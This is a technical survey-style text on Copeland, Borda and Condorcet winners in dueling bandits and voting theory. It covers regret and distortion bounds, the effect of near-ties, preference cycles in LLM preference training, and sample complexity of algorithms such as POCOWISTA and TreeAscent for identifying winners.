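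That may change when there are more options or when the voters care about different things. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) finds that, with three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to split a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. In its probabilistic model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) replaces voters with measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and finds a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Its method makes cycles easier to find, since it searches many combinations of measures and models and needs only one cycle per subject.

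### What preference training aims for

The question mostly doesn't arise in preference training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs with high rewards. The reward model gives each output one score, so it can't represent a cycle. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, describe Borda as the method of choice in preference learning.

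One response is to treat cycles as mistakes. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) presents a training method that filters out judgments involved in cycles, on the assumption that they are often unreliable. The paper notes that the filter may discard valid preferences when a cycle is genuine.

Other methods replace the single score with an equilibrium. In 2023, Rémi Munos and co-workers proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model toward a policy that no other policy beats on average. In 2024, Gokul Swamy and co-workers proposed a method that trains a model by comparing its own outputs with one another. Both aim for what Dudík and colleagues call a von Neumann winner, with possible outputs as the arms. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. A lottery suits language models because they already sample their outputs at random.

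None of these methods is designed to find a Copeland winner, and the clone objection may explain why. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. If training counted wins over outputs, an answer could win by beating a thousand rewordings of one weak rival. The Copeland rule fits better when developers choose from a short list of finished models.

Liu and colleagues provide a rough comparison of Copeland with Borda. For each matrix of pairwise win rates among seven models, they looked for the best-fitting order and measured how far short of it simpler rankings fell, on a normalized scale. On matrices with cycles, the average shortfall was 0.071 for ranking by Copeland score and 0.099 for Borda. Copeland also did better over all 3,600 matrices, but Borda was slightly ahead in simulations with 14 items and a different source of cycles. The measure applies to whole rankings, so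 it doesn't show which rule picks the better single winner.

### How much welfare a Copeland winner can lose

Alipour and Goyal ask how much worse off people can be with the Copeland winner than with the best option. In their model, each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for each option and prefers X to Z with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_X − u_Z))),

where u_X and u_Z are the voter's utilities. A higher β means less noise. A voter with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. The distortion of a voting rule is the best option's average utility divided by that of the option the rule picks, in the worst case. For Copeland, with many voters, it is at most

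β (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.2 at β = 1 and 5.1 at β = 5. The number of options doesn't matter. Borda has the same bound, and maximal lotteries have exactly half of it.

The proof compares the Copeland winner W with the best option B. U denotes average utility and t denotes (1 − e^(−β)) / (1 + e^(−β)), so the bound is β/t.

1. If W beats B directly, U_B / U_W is at most β/(2t).
2. If B beats W, there must be an option Y that beats B and loses to W. Otherwise B would beat everything that W beats, as well as W itself, and would have a higher score.
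3. The logistic curve is never steeper than β/4, so an option with low utility can beat Y only if many voters care little for Y. But Y also beats B, which limits how many such voters there can be. Together, these facts give (U_B − U_Y) t ≤ β U_W / 2.
4. If U_Y is at least half of U_B, applying step 1 to W and Y gives the bound. If it is less than half, step 3 gives it.

This argument uses only the fact that W beats B or beats an arm that beats B. Every arm in the uncovered set has that property, so the bound holds for the whole set.

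Alipour and Goyal also show that the bound is nearly tight when β is large. In a version of their example, about 20% of voters assign utilities near 1 to B and Y and 0 to W. Another 20% assign 1 to B, 0.5/β to W and 0 to Y. The remaining 60% assign 0.5/β to W and 0 to B and Y. W then narrowly beats Y, Y narrowly beats B, and B beats W with about 62% of the vote. Each option has one win, and the tie-breaking rule picks W. The average utility is about 0.39 for B and about 0.40/β for W, so the distortion is about 0.98β.

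All three options in this example are Copeland winners, so a learner that settled on W would have no Copeland regret. The Copeland score ignores the one clear margin, which favors B. Rounding the margins instead of ignoring them doesn't fully solve the problem. Alipour and Goyal prove that any deterministic rule that uses only margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large.

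These results still favor Copeland over rules that count only first choices. Plurality, which picks the option that most voters rank first, has a distortion that grows with the smaller of e^β and the number of options. Without noise in the votes, the comparison reverses, and Copeland and Borda have no finite bound. Alipour and Goyal also note that distortion has a weakness as a measure because it is a ratio, while voters respond to differences in utility. When two options are both close to worthless but one is many times better, the worse one can therefore get nearly half the votes, and choosing it counts as a large loss in the ratio.

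In preference training, developers also usually keep the new model close to a reference model. Paul Gölz and co-workers found, as Alipour and Goyal summarize, that under this constraint Borda's distortion grows exponentially in β, while that of maximal lotteries grows only linearly. Borda does badly because it can compare the allowed policies mostly with outputs that the reference model rarely produces, and seldom with one another. This supports using lotteries rather than Borda in training, but it doesn't show how a Copeland rule would do.

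## Near-ties: why no guarantee is free of the gap

Ignoring margins also makes a Copeland winner harder to learn. An arm gets the same credit for winning 50.01% of its duels against another arm as for winning 90%, so one near-tie can decide which arm is the winner. However small the gap is, a non-winner has at least one win fewer than the winner, so each play of it adds at least 1/(K − 1) to the regret on the scale of Zoghi and colleagues. Together, these facts rule out any useful regret bound that depends only on K and T.

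### Five arms and one near-tie

In this matrix, Δ is a very small positive number:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 + Δ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Arm 2 | 0.5 − Δ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Arm 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Arm 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Arm 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In matrix M₁, arm 1 has three wins, arms 2, 3 and 5 have two each, and arm 4 has one, so arm 1 is the only Copeland winner. M₂ is the same matrix except that arm 2 beats arm 1 by Δ, which gives arm 2 three wins and makes it the only winner. Neither matrix has a Condorcet winner. The other nine pairs have a gap of 0.3 and take only about 77 duels each to settle in a run of a million.

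Let N₁ and N₂ be the number of times the learner plays arms 1 and 2, counting a duel of an arm against itself as two plays. Each of the 2T plays adds at least 1/4 to the regret if the arm is not a winner, so the regret is at least (2T − N₁)/4 in M₁ and (2T − N₂)/4 in M₂. If the learner can't tell the matrices apart, N₁ and N₂ have the same averages in both. Since N₁ + N₂ is at most 2T, the two average regrets add up to at least T/2, so at least one of them is T/4 or more.

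For a gap above zero, the matrices are not quite identical, but only duels between arms 1 and 2 provide any evidence about which one is true. The KL divergence between the two possible coins for that pair is about 8Δ², so a run of T duels provides at most 8TΔ² in total. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs between M₁ and M₂ by at most 2Δ√T. The learner's average share of plays of arm 1 can't differ by more than that either, so in one of the matrices its regret is at least

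(T/4) × (1 − 2Δ√T).

In a run of a million rounds with Δ = 0.0001, this value is 200,000. When the gap is undetectable, no learner can keep its regret below T/4 in both matrices, and a learner that always duels arm 1 against arm 2 has a regret of exactly T/4 in each. All these values are half as large on the scale that Komiyama and colleagues use.

Adding arms that lose to all five original ones lowers the bound to T/(K − 1), but only because one near-tie then changes the normalized score less. With many near-ties the regret can be larger. If one arm beats all the others but every gap in the matrix is too small to detect, the learner can do no better than guess. Without ties, the average normalized score of all arms is 1/2 and the winner's is 1, so the average regret from guessing is 1 per round for any K. A Condorcet winner therefore doesn't make Copeland regret easier to bound.

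The closest published statement appears to be a footnote in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020), which states without proof that a Copeland winner is learnable only under an assumption about the gap.

### Why the log T bounds still hold

The log T bounds fix a matrix and then let T grow, while the argument above fixes T and then picks a matrix with a small enough gap. In M₁, a duel between arms 1 and 2 costs 1/4, and settling the pair takes about ln T / (2Δ²) duels, so the regret from this pair is about ln T / (8Δ²). The lower bound of Komiyama and colleagues includes the same amount, because reversing this one pair would stop arm 1 from being a winner. For a million rounds:

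| Gap between arms 1 and 2 | Duels to settle the pair | Regret from those duels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 690 | 170 |
| 0.01 | 69,000 | 17,000 |
| 0.003 | 770,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.001 | 6,900,000 | 1,700,000 |

The figure in the last row is impossible in a run of this length, because even playing arm 4 against itself in every round would give a regret of only a million. The formula exceeds T/4 when the gap falls below √(ln T / (2T)), about 0.0026 here, and is not useful for gaps that small.

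A learner can still reduce its regret in this range by accepting a higher risk of error than 1/T. Suppose the gap is 0.001 and the learner already knows that only arms 1 and 2 can be the winner. If it duels them 200,000 times and commits to the one that is ahead, it picks the wrong arm about 19% of the time, and its average regret is about 124,000, about half of T/4. With a gap of 0.0001, logarithmic growth can't begin until after about a billion rounds.

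### Near-ties a learner can ignore

Near-ties don't cause this problem when some arm is a Copeland winner however they come out, because the learner can play that arm without settling them. The two closest pairs of the five search rankers are an example.

Near-ties have to be considered together, however. Among the same five rankers, arm 2 beats arm 1 by 0.016. If that result were reversed, arm 1 would beat every other arm, so arm 1 is a winner either way. Arm 1 beats arm 3 by 0.019, and by the same reasoning arm 3 is a winner either way. But if both results were uncertain, no arm could be guaranteed to be a winner, because reversing only the first makes arm 1 the sole winner and reversing only the second makes arm 3 the sole winner.

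Gaps of this size are effectively near-ties in a short experiment. After 1,000 duels between arms 1 and 2, the weaker arm would still be ahead about one time in six.

### Condorcet regret

Condorcet regret avoids the problem because a mistake adds only as much regret as the gap. Committing to an arm that loses to the best one by Δ adds ΔT regret over T rounds, while finding the better arm adds regret of order log T / Δ. The worst case is when these are equal, at a gap of about √(log T / T), which gives regret of order √(T log T). For K arms, the best possible rate is √(KT).

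Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, proved a bound of this kind for an algorithm called Versatile-DB. Its expected regret against any fixed arm is at most 4√(KT) + 1. The bound holds without assuming a gap or a Condorcet winner, even if the preferences change from round to round. For five arms and a million rounds it is about 8,900, compared with the Copeland regret of 250,000 that a hidden near-tie can cause.

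Versatile-DB runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one for each side of the duel. Each copy picks an arm and has a loss of 1 if that arm loses the duel, so the two losses add up to 1. If both copies had played a fixed arm k against the same opponents, their expected losses would have added up to 2 minus the sum of k's chances of beating each of the two arms that were played. The difference between these totals is twice the dueling regret, so the dueling regret is the average of the two copies' regrets. Each copy's opponent keeps changing as the other copy learns, so the bandit algorithm must work for arbitrary sequences of losses. Such algorithms with regret of order √(KT) already existed.

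When there is a Condorcet winner, the same algorithm also has a regret bound of order log T / Δ_i, summed over the other arms. According to Saha and Gaillard, earlier bounds for finite runs contained an extra constant of order 1/Δ_min², which allows worst-case regret of order T^(2/3).

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* proves that √(KT) is also a lower bound when preferences can change. It extends the upper bound to comparisons of m arms in which the learner sees only the overall winner. Its algorithm fills all m places with copies of two arms, and its regret is at most 8√(KT) + 2 for any m if one arm is the Condorcet winner throughout.

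Saha and Gaillard's bound still holds without a Condorcet winner. On a fixed matrix, dividing the bound by T shows that, with five arms and a million rounds, no arm beats the learner's mix of plays more than about 50.9% of the time. That mix is therefore close to a von Neumann winner.

### Borda regret

Borda regret measures how far each chosen arm's chance of beating a random opponent falls below the best arm's. Saha, Koren and Mansour gave an algorithm whose expected regret is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). This bound again doesn't depend on a gap, and it holds even when preferences change. They also proved a lower bound of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), using a fixed preference matrix.

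Their matrix divides the arms into a good half and a bad half. Arms within each half are evenly matched, and good arms beat bad ones with probability 0.9. The exception is one good arm, which the learner has to find and which beats the bad arms with probability 0.9 + ε. Only duels between good and bad arms help to find it, and each adds about 0.2 to the regret, since the bad arm's Borda score is about 0.4 lower. Finding the best arm takes on the order of K/ε² such duels. Playing another good arm throughout leads to regret on the order of εT. The two regrets are equal when ε is of order (K/T)^(1/3), and both are then of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

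*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a T^(2/3) lower bound on regret for fixed preferences in a model that describes arms by numerical features. The higher rate comes partly from counting the regret of both arms in the duel. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) counts only the better arm's regret and proves an upper bound of order √(KT log K). The learner can then choose one arm at random without adding regret, while playing the arm that looks best as the other.

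Borda regret has the same 1/Δ² cost of exploration as Copeland regret, so that factor alone doesn't rule out a bound without gaps. The difference is in what a mistake costs:

| Regret | Cost per round of playing an arm with gap Δ | Cost of finding the better arm | Worst case over all gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Δ | K log T / Δ | √(KT) |
| Borda | Δ, measured in Borda scores | K log T / Δ² | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
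| Copeland | at least 2/(K − 1) | log T / Δ² for fixed K | proportional to T |

The Borda guarantee is still weak for short runs. With five arms and a million rounds, Saha and colleagues' upper bound on regret is about 120,000, or 12% of the rounds. With 100 million rounds, it is about 2.6% of the rounds.

### The weighted Borda score

Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, showed that Condorcet and Borda regret are two cases of one definition. They give each arm i the score

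b(i, w) = Σ over j of w_j p_ij,

where the weights w_j add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the Borda score. With all the weight on the Condorcet winner c, arm c scores 1/2 and arm i scores p_ic, so arm i's shortfall is exactly the gap by which it loses to c.

In the Condorcet case, the weights depend on which arm is c. The learner doesn't know this, so Suk and Agarwal's algorithm tracks K possible scores for each arm, one for each opponent that might be the Condorcet winner. They mainly studied preferences that change over time, and their bound for Borda regret has the best possible dependence on the number of important changes in the winner. For Condorcet regret, their algorithm requires one arm to beat every opponent by at least as much as any other arm does. Even with a fixed winner, its bound is of order K^(2/3) T^(2/3), which is worse than √(KT). The framework covers both definitions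 of regret, but it doesn't yet give a single algorithm optimal for both.

The Copeland score is a score with equal, fixed weights, except that each p_ij is first rounded to 0 or 1. Because of this rounding, the normalized Copeland scores of arms 1 and 2 change by 1/4 between M₁ and M₂, while a score with fixed weights on the unrounded p_ij changes by at most 2Δ.

### A tolerance band around one half

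One remedy is to stop counting narrow wins. In their paper on RankEl, Busa-Fekete and colleagues described ranking as a "non-smooth" operation, since a tiny change in one probability can change the order, and introduced a tolerance ε. For each arm, they count the clear wins, where its probability of winning exceeds 1/2 by more than ε, and the near-ties, where that probability is within ε of 1/2. An arm ranks below another only if it has fewer clear wins and near-ties combined than the other has clear wins. The later survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues misprints this inequality, so that two tied arms would each rank above the other.

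RankEl stops testing a pair once the confidence interval no longer contains the whole band from 1/2 − ε to 1/2 + ε, so even an exact tie takes a limited number of duels. If every arm that doesn't rank below another counts as a winner, a simple learner can use this tolerance to get a regret bound that doesn't depend on the gaps. The learner duels each pair ln T / (2ε²) times, credits a win to whichever arm is ahead, and then plays the arm with the most credited wins.

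Except for errors with probability at most 1/T per pair, the learner credits every clear win correctly and can be wrong only about near-ties. The chosen arm therefore has at least as many clear wins and near-ties combined as any other arm has clear wins, and in that sense it doesn't rank below any other arm. For five arms and a million rounds, this takes about 77,000 duels in total with ε = 0.03, and about 690,000 with ε = 0.01.

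A larger ε makes the definition of a winner less selective. Among the five search rankers, arms 1, 2 and 3 are still the winners with ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.02, no arm ranks below any other, so even arm 5, which loses to all the others, is acceptable.

*A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) uses a different version, which gives each arm half a point for a near-tie. With ε = 0.02, this makes arm 2 the only winner among the five rankers. In M₁ and M₂, arms 1 and 2 both score 2.5, so the learner can play either.

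Half points still leave a sudden jump in scores, but it is half as large and occurs at the edges of the band. Suppose arms 2 and 4 in M₁ are exactly tied, and arm 1 beats arm 2 by almost exactly ε. If the true gap is slightly more than ε, arm 1 scores 3 and arm 2 scores 2.5. If it is slightly less, arm 1 scores 2.5 and arm 2 scores 3. The earlier argument then gives a regret of at least about T/8. The version by Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoids this, because an arm that is acceptable with a pair just outside the band is still acceptable with that pair just inside it.

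Zoghi and colleagues left a tolerant version of their algorithms to future work. Their analysis of SCB allows an approximate winner, but the tolerance applies to the number of losses, and SCB still has to determine which option wins in every pair it draws. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* instead lets users report that they have no preference.

### Targets that use margins

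The other remedy is to stop counting wins and aim for a Borda or von Neumann winner instead. A learner with no Borda regret can have large Copeland regret even when it knows the whole matrix. In the earlier three-arm example, the Borda winner B loses to the Condorcet winner A, but users prefer A to B only 51% of the time. Playing B against itself still adds 1 to the Copeland regret each round.

A lottery that plays arms 1 and 2 half the time each is nearly a von Neumann winner in both M₁ and M₂. It breaks even against arms 3 and 4, beats arm 5 with probability 0.8, and loses to the better of arms 1 and 2 by only Δ/2. The learner can play it without knowing which of the two is better. The lottery's Copeland regret is T/4 in both matrices, which is the best any learner can guarantee when the gap is too small to detect.

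## 2023 to 2026: how many duels it takes to name a winner and stop

Regret is a good measure when the duels happen in a live product. A search engine shows every comparison to a real user, so it matters whether the learner compares good rankers or bad ones. But many comparisons happen before a release. When attorneys judge pairs of AI-written answers, each comparison takes their time whether the answers are good or bad, and no client sees the bad ones. The relevant measure is then the number of comparisons they need to pick a winner.

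In this version of the problem, called identification, the learner picks pairs to duel, decides when to stop, and names an arm. For every preference matrix without ties, that arm must be a Copeland winner with probability at least 1 − δ. Performance is measured by the number of duels used. Finding which arm of a pair is preferred takes about ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²) duels instead of ln T / (2Δ²). At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, while ln T is 13.8 for a run of a million rounds.

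Duels between two Copeland winners add no regret, but they do count toward the number of duels needed to name a winner. For the five rankers, the plan that needs the fewest duels settles four pairs to show that arm 2 is a winner. With δ = 0.05 it takes about 12,600 duels, about 10,000 of them between winners.

### The shortest proof that an arm is a winner

Suppose for a moment that one duel is enough to show which arm beats which. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, looked for the smallest set of results that guarantees an arm's win however the remaining pairs turn out. They wanted short explanations to show to voters. For a Condorcet winner the answer is K − 1 results. For any other Copeland winner it is exactly

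(K − 1) × L_C.

The winner has L_C losses, so the proof has to show that each of the other K − 1 arms has at least L_C losses too. Each result gives one arm one loss, and the winner's own victories count, so the proof needs (K − 1) × L_C results. For the five rankers this is 4 × 1 = 4, the same four pairs as in the plan above. With 136 arms, it is 135 of the 9,180 pairs if L_C = 1, but L_C can be as high as 67, and the proof then needs 9,045 pairs.

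For a given matrix, the shortest proof is the same size for every winner, but when duels are noisy, some of these proofs can take far more duels than others. By the estimates for a million rounds, the proof takes 58,000 duels for arm 2, 67,000 for arm 1, and about 520,000 for arm 3, because arm 3's proof includes its near-tie with arm 4.

Contet and colleagues also show that K − 1 results are enough to prove that an arm belongs to the uncovered set, whatever L_C is. Alipour and Goyal's welfare bound applies to every arm in that set, so someone who wants only that guarantee needs a much shorter proof, although finding such an arm may take more comparisons than proving that it belongs to the set.

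### Duels that end in "no preference"

People comparing two things often have no preference, but the learners described so far require a choice. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* allows "no preference" as a third result. An arm gets one point for each opponent against which a win is the most likely result, and half a point for each opponent against which "no preference" is the most likely result.

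Letting users answer "no preference" can make near-ties easy to settle. Suppose 28% of users prefer A, 27% prefer B and 45% don't care. If the users who don't care have to choose and they split evenly, A wins 50.5% of duels, and settling the pair takes about 60,000 duels at δ = 0.05. If they can say that they don't care, about 150 duels are enough to show that "no preference" is the most common answer. The hard pairs are then those where "no preference" is almost exactly as common as a preference for one of the arms.

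### A lower bound on the number of duels

The paper also proves a lower bound for ordinary duels, which had been missing until then. If there is a single Copeland winner and no Condorcet winner, the expected number of duels is at least

ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ over the other arms j of [L_j / (L_j − L_C + 1)] / D_j.

L_j is the number of arms that beat arm j. D_j is the KL divergence between the outcome of arm j's most one-sided loss and the outcome of the same duel with the two arms' win probabilities swapped. It is about 8Δ² when Δ, the distance of those probabilities from 1/2, is small.

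The fraction 1/(L_j − L_C + 1) comes from Komiyama and colleagues' bound on ECW-RMED's constant. Arm j would overtake the winner if L_j − L_C + 1 of its losses were really wins, so on average each loss needs at least that fraction of full evidence.

The sum is largest when many arms are almost as good as the winner. With 101 arms, if the winner beats 51 others, one arm beats 49 and the rest beat 50 each, most of the fractions are 50/2 = 25 and the sum is about 2,500. If the winner beats 60 arms and the others beat about 50 each, the sum is about 450.

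In the first case, the number of duels grows as K²/Δ². This fits the K(L_C + log K) growth that Zoghi and colleagues gave for Scalable Copeland Bandits, because L_C is about K/2 here.

The formula is much less informative about gaps, because D_j uses only the widest gap by which arm j loses. In the matrix M₁ from the previous section, arm 1 is the only winner because it beats arm 2 by a tiny gap Δ. With Δ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a lower bound of about 10 duels, while an earlier step of the same proof, applied only to arms 1 and 2, gives about 265,000.

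### POCOWISTA

The paper's algorithm, POCOWISTA ("potential Copeland winner stays"), tracks two scores for each arm. The current score is the number of points won so far, and the potential score adds one point for every opponent the arm has not yet met.

1. It picks the arm with the highest potential score.
2. As opponent, it picks the arm with the highest current score among those the first arm has not met.
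3. It duels this pair until a statistical test shows which result is most likely, allowing an error probability of δ divided by the number of pairs.
4. It updates the scores of both arms.
5. It stops when some arm's current score is at least as high as every other arm's potential score, and names that arm.

Choosing a strong opponent in step 2 helps because the result is likely to lower the potential score of a serious rival. The test in step 3 can stop at any time. It takes the two most common results so far, computes the chance that a fair coin would split exactly that way, and multiplies it by the number of duels plus one. It stops when the product is at most half of the allowed error. With 20 arms and δ = 0.05, settling a pair takes 18 duels if one arm wins them all and about 590 if it wins 60% of them. The theorem's bound for the second case is about 22,600 duels, which is very loose.

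The theorem adds up the duels needed for every pair, including those that POCOWISTA skips, so its bound is of order K² log K / Δ² even when L_C is small. The bounds for SAVAGE and PBR have the same weakness.

A variant, TRA-POCOWISTA, assumes that preferences are transitive. When arm i beats arm j, it also credits i with a win over every arm that j beats. It then needs to settle at most K pairs, which reduces the number of duels to order K log K / Δ². If no two arms are tied, transitivity puts the arms in a strict order with a Condorcet winner at the top, which rules out the cycles that motivate the Copeland rule.

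The researchers tested the algorithms on random matrices of 20 arms, without indifference, over 100 runs. These are the average numbers of duels at δ = 0.05:

| | Gaps of at least 0.1 | Harder problems, gaps of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| POCOWISTA | 3,600 | 69,000 |
| TRA-POCOWISTA | 1,900 | 9,300 |
| SAVAGE | 27,000 | 190,000 |

They report that no algorithm ever named a wrong arm, which is hard to believe for TRA-POCOWISTA if the matrices were random. In a random 20-arm matrix, the best arm typically loses to five or six others, so proving that it is the winner takes at least about 100 pairs. TRA-POCOWISTA's duels in the first column would then average about 19 per pair, and its test needs at least 14 for each pair even when one arm wins every time. Either the matrices were much closer to a consistent order than random ones would be, or some errors went uncounted. POCOWISTA's 3,600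 duels also look too few for 100 pairs.

On matrices with a Condorcet winner, POCOWISTA needed about 30% more duels than SELECT on the easier problems and 50% more on the harder ones. This is a good result because SELECT is a specialized method that received the smallest gap as an input, while POCOWISTA neither receives the gap nor assumes that a Condorcet winner exists.

### Condorcet winners: finding an opponent and certifying the loss

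If a learner knows that a Condorcet winner exists, it can eliminate each other arm by proving a single loss, as in Komiyama and colleagues' 2015 bound. An arm's most one-sided loss takes the fewest duels to prove, but the learner doesn't know which opponent that loss is against. Saad and colleagues worked out how many duels the search for that opponent takes.

For each arm i other than the winner, choose a number s_i and let Δ_i be the gap of the arm's s_i-th widest loss. There are then s_i opponents that beat arm i by at least Δ_i. A random opponent is one of them with probability of about s_i/K, so the learner has to try about K/s_i opponents, with about 1/Δ_i² duels each. Once it has found one, it needs about ln(1/δ)/Δ_i² duels to be sure of the loss. Over all the arms, this gives

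- search: Σ K/(s_i Δ_i²), plus ln(1/δ) times the largest single term of that sum,
- certification: Σ ln(1/δ)/Δ_i².

The alternative is direct verification, in which the learner duels the winner, arm 1, against every other arm. This takes ln(1/δ) × Σ 1/Δ_{1i}² duels. Saad and colleagues' algorithm needs roughly the smaller of this number and the lowest total for search and certification over all choices of s_i. It doesn't have to be given the best s_i or told which number is smaller.

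Suppose there are 100 arms, the winner beats each of the others by 0.02, and each of the others loses to ten arms by 0.3 (s_i = 10). The remaining pairs are nearly tied. With δ = 0.05, direct verification takes about 741,000 duels. The search takes 11,300 and certification 3,300, about a fiftieth as many in total. If each of the others lost to only one arm by 0.3, the search would take 113,000 duels and certification would still take 3,300. These figures are useful only for comparison, because the theorem's bound omits constants and logarithmic factors, including one raised to the sixth power.

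For any matrix without ties, the researchers can rearrange the entries so that the learner has no advance information about where the informative losses are. With probability at least δ, any correct learner then needs roughly as many duels as this algorithm's search for those losses. The expected number of duels may not include this search. In 2016 Zohar Karnin gave a method whose expected number of duels, for very small δ, includes only certification against each arm's best opponent. Saad and colleagues show that an unlucky run can need more duels than this by a factor of up to about K.

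Their algorithm eliminates arms in rounds. Each round, it scores every remaining arm using the arm's result against the strongest opponent the algorithm can find among all K arms and a low quantile of the arm's results against the remaining arms. It drops the worst eighth and continues until one arm is left. If the evidence is too weak to certify that arm, the algorithm starts again with twice as many duels.

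In simulations with 100 to 900 arms, the number of duels it needed grew more slowly than for Karnin's method or a method based on direct verification. With 64 arms, Karnin's method was sometimes competitive. The researchers replaced the conservative constants in all three methods with smaller fixed ones, so the simulations compare practical behavior and don't test the guarantees.

### When one loss is not enough

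A Copeland winner can lose to some arms, so a single loss doesn't rule an arm out. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026) counts the results needed to prove that an arm is not a Copeland winner, whatever happens in the other pairs. If an arm loses more than half of its pairs, about K/2 of those losses are enough, because some arm always wins at least half of its pairs. Ruling out an arm with a better record takes K − 1 or K results, since the proof must also show that another arm scores higher. Ruling out arm 4 of the five rankers takes three losses. Ruling out a poor arm among 136 takes 68 losses, whereas one would be enough if a Condorcet winner were guaranteed.

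The learner needs fewer losses to rule out an arm if it has already shown that some other arm has a high score. So a Copeland learner usually has to duel its favorite, which a Condorcet learner could avoid.

In a modified version of the 100-arm example, the best arm loses to two others and beats the remaining 97 by 0.02. The learner could prove two losses for every other arm with few duels, but then one mistake about the best arm's wins could change the answer. All 97 wins therefore need full evidence, which takes about 726,000 duels by a rough estimate, out of a total of about 755,000.

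Alternatively, the learner could prove all ten clear losses of every other arm. The favorite would then stay a winner unless nine of its 97 wins were really losses, so each win needs only a ninth of the full evidence. The favorite needs about 81,000 duels, and the total, including a search through nearly all opponents, is about 225,000. This is 15 times as many as in the Condorcet version but less than a third of the number in the first plan. A Copeland learner would therefore have to choose both how many losses to prove for each arm and which opponents to use.

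This is only an estimate, and the work described here contains no theorem of this form for Copeland winners. Saad and colleagues compare their result with the 2015 identification bound of Zoghi and colleagues. When there is a Condorcet winner, that bound is ln(1/δ) times the maximum, over arms i, of the sum of 1/Δ_ij² over i's opponents j. It is at least as large as the number of duels direct verification takes, because the maximum includes the winner's own sum.

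### A tree that needs an undefeated arm

*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* uses one identification method for stopping with a winner and for keeping regret low. It assumes a Condorcet winner and no ties between arms.

The method, TreeAscent, starts with any arm as champion and divides the others into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to half of all arms. It holds a knockout tournament in each block, and the block's winner then plays the current champion. One pass compares only K − 1 pairs. Only errors in the Condorcet winner's own matches can eliminate it, so the algorithm can allow the most error in the early rounds of the large blocks, where most of the matches take place, and still find the winner in about (K/Δ²) × (ln(1/δ) + ln(1/Δ)) duels, where Δ is the smallest gap.

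To keep regret low, the learner then plays the arm it found against itself and repeats the identification from time to time, which gives regret of order K log T. Weak regret is zero whenever at least one of the two arms is the winner. To keep it low, the learner duels its current champion against every other arm and replaces the champion if it loses. The expected total weak regret stays bounded no matter how long the run is.

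A knockout tournament can eliminate a Copeland winner in a single match. In Dudík and colleagues' five-arm example, arm 4 is the only Copeland winner but loses to arm 1, so it is out as soon as the two meet. If the better arm wins every match, a chain of wins links the champion to every other arm. The champion is therefore in the top cycle, but in this example the top cycle contains all five arms.

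### Voters who answer without noise

*The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies elections in which each voter has a fixed ranking, so the uncertainty comes only from unasked questions. Each query asks one voter for their next favorite option, and the algorithm stops when the answers guarantee the winner. Its competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio of the number of queries it makes to the fewest that someone who already knew all the rankings would need to guarantee the winner.

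The competitive ratio grows in proportion to the number of options, m, for every rule, including Copeland, that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. Shah and Yu's algorithm for Borda has a ratio of order √m, and the best possible ratio for plurality is 2.

Their hard case for Copeland has a Condorcet winner, w, and a close rival, c. Almost half of the voters put w first. Almost all of the others put w and c in the last two places, and most of them prefer c, but two prefer w, which gives w its majority over c. The algorithm can't identify those two voters without reading nearly everyone's ranking to the end. With 10,000 voters and 20 options, it needs at least about 95,000 queries, while about 5,100 would be enough to prove the result if the two voters were already known. Most of the queries therefore go to finding the informative answers, even though there is no noise and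 w is undefeated.

Real elections were much easier. Shah and Yu used an integer program to compute the fewest queries that prove the winner in over 7,000 sets of real rankings. They compared this minimum with a simple method that asks every voter for their first choice, then their second, and so on, skipping voters who have already ranked every option that could still win. The simple method typically needed about twice the minimum under Copeland and most other rules, and this ratio did not clearly rise with the number of options.
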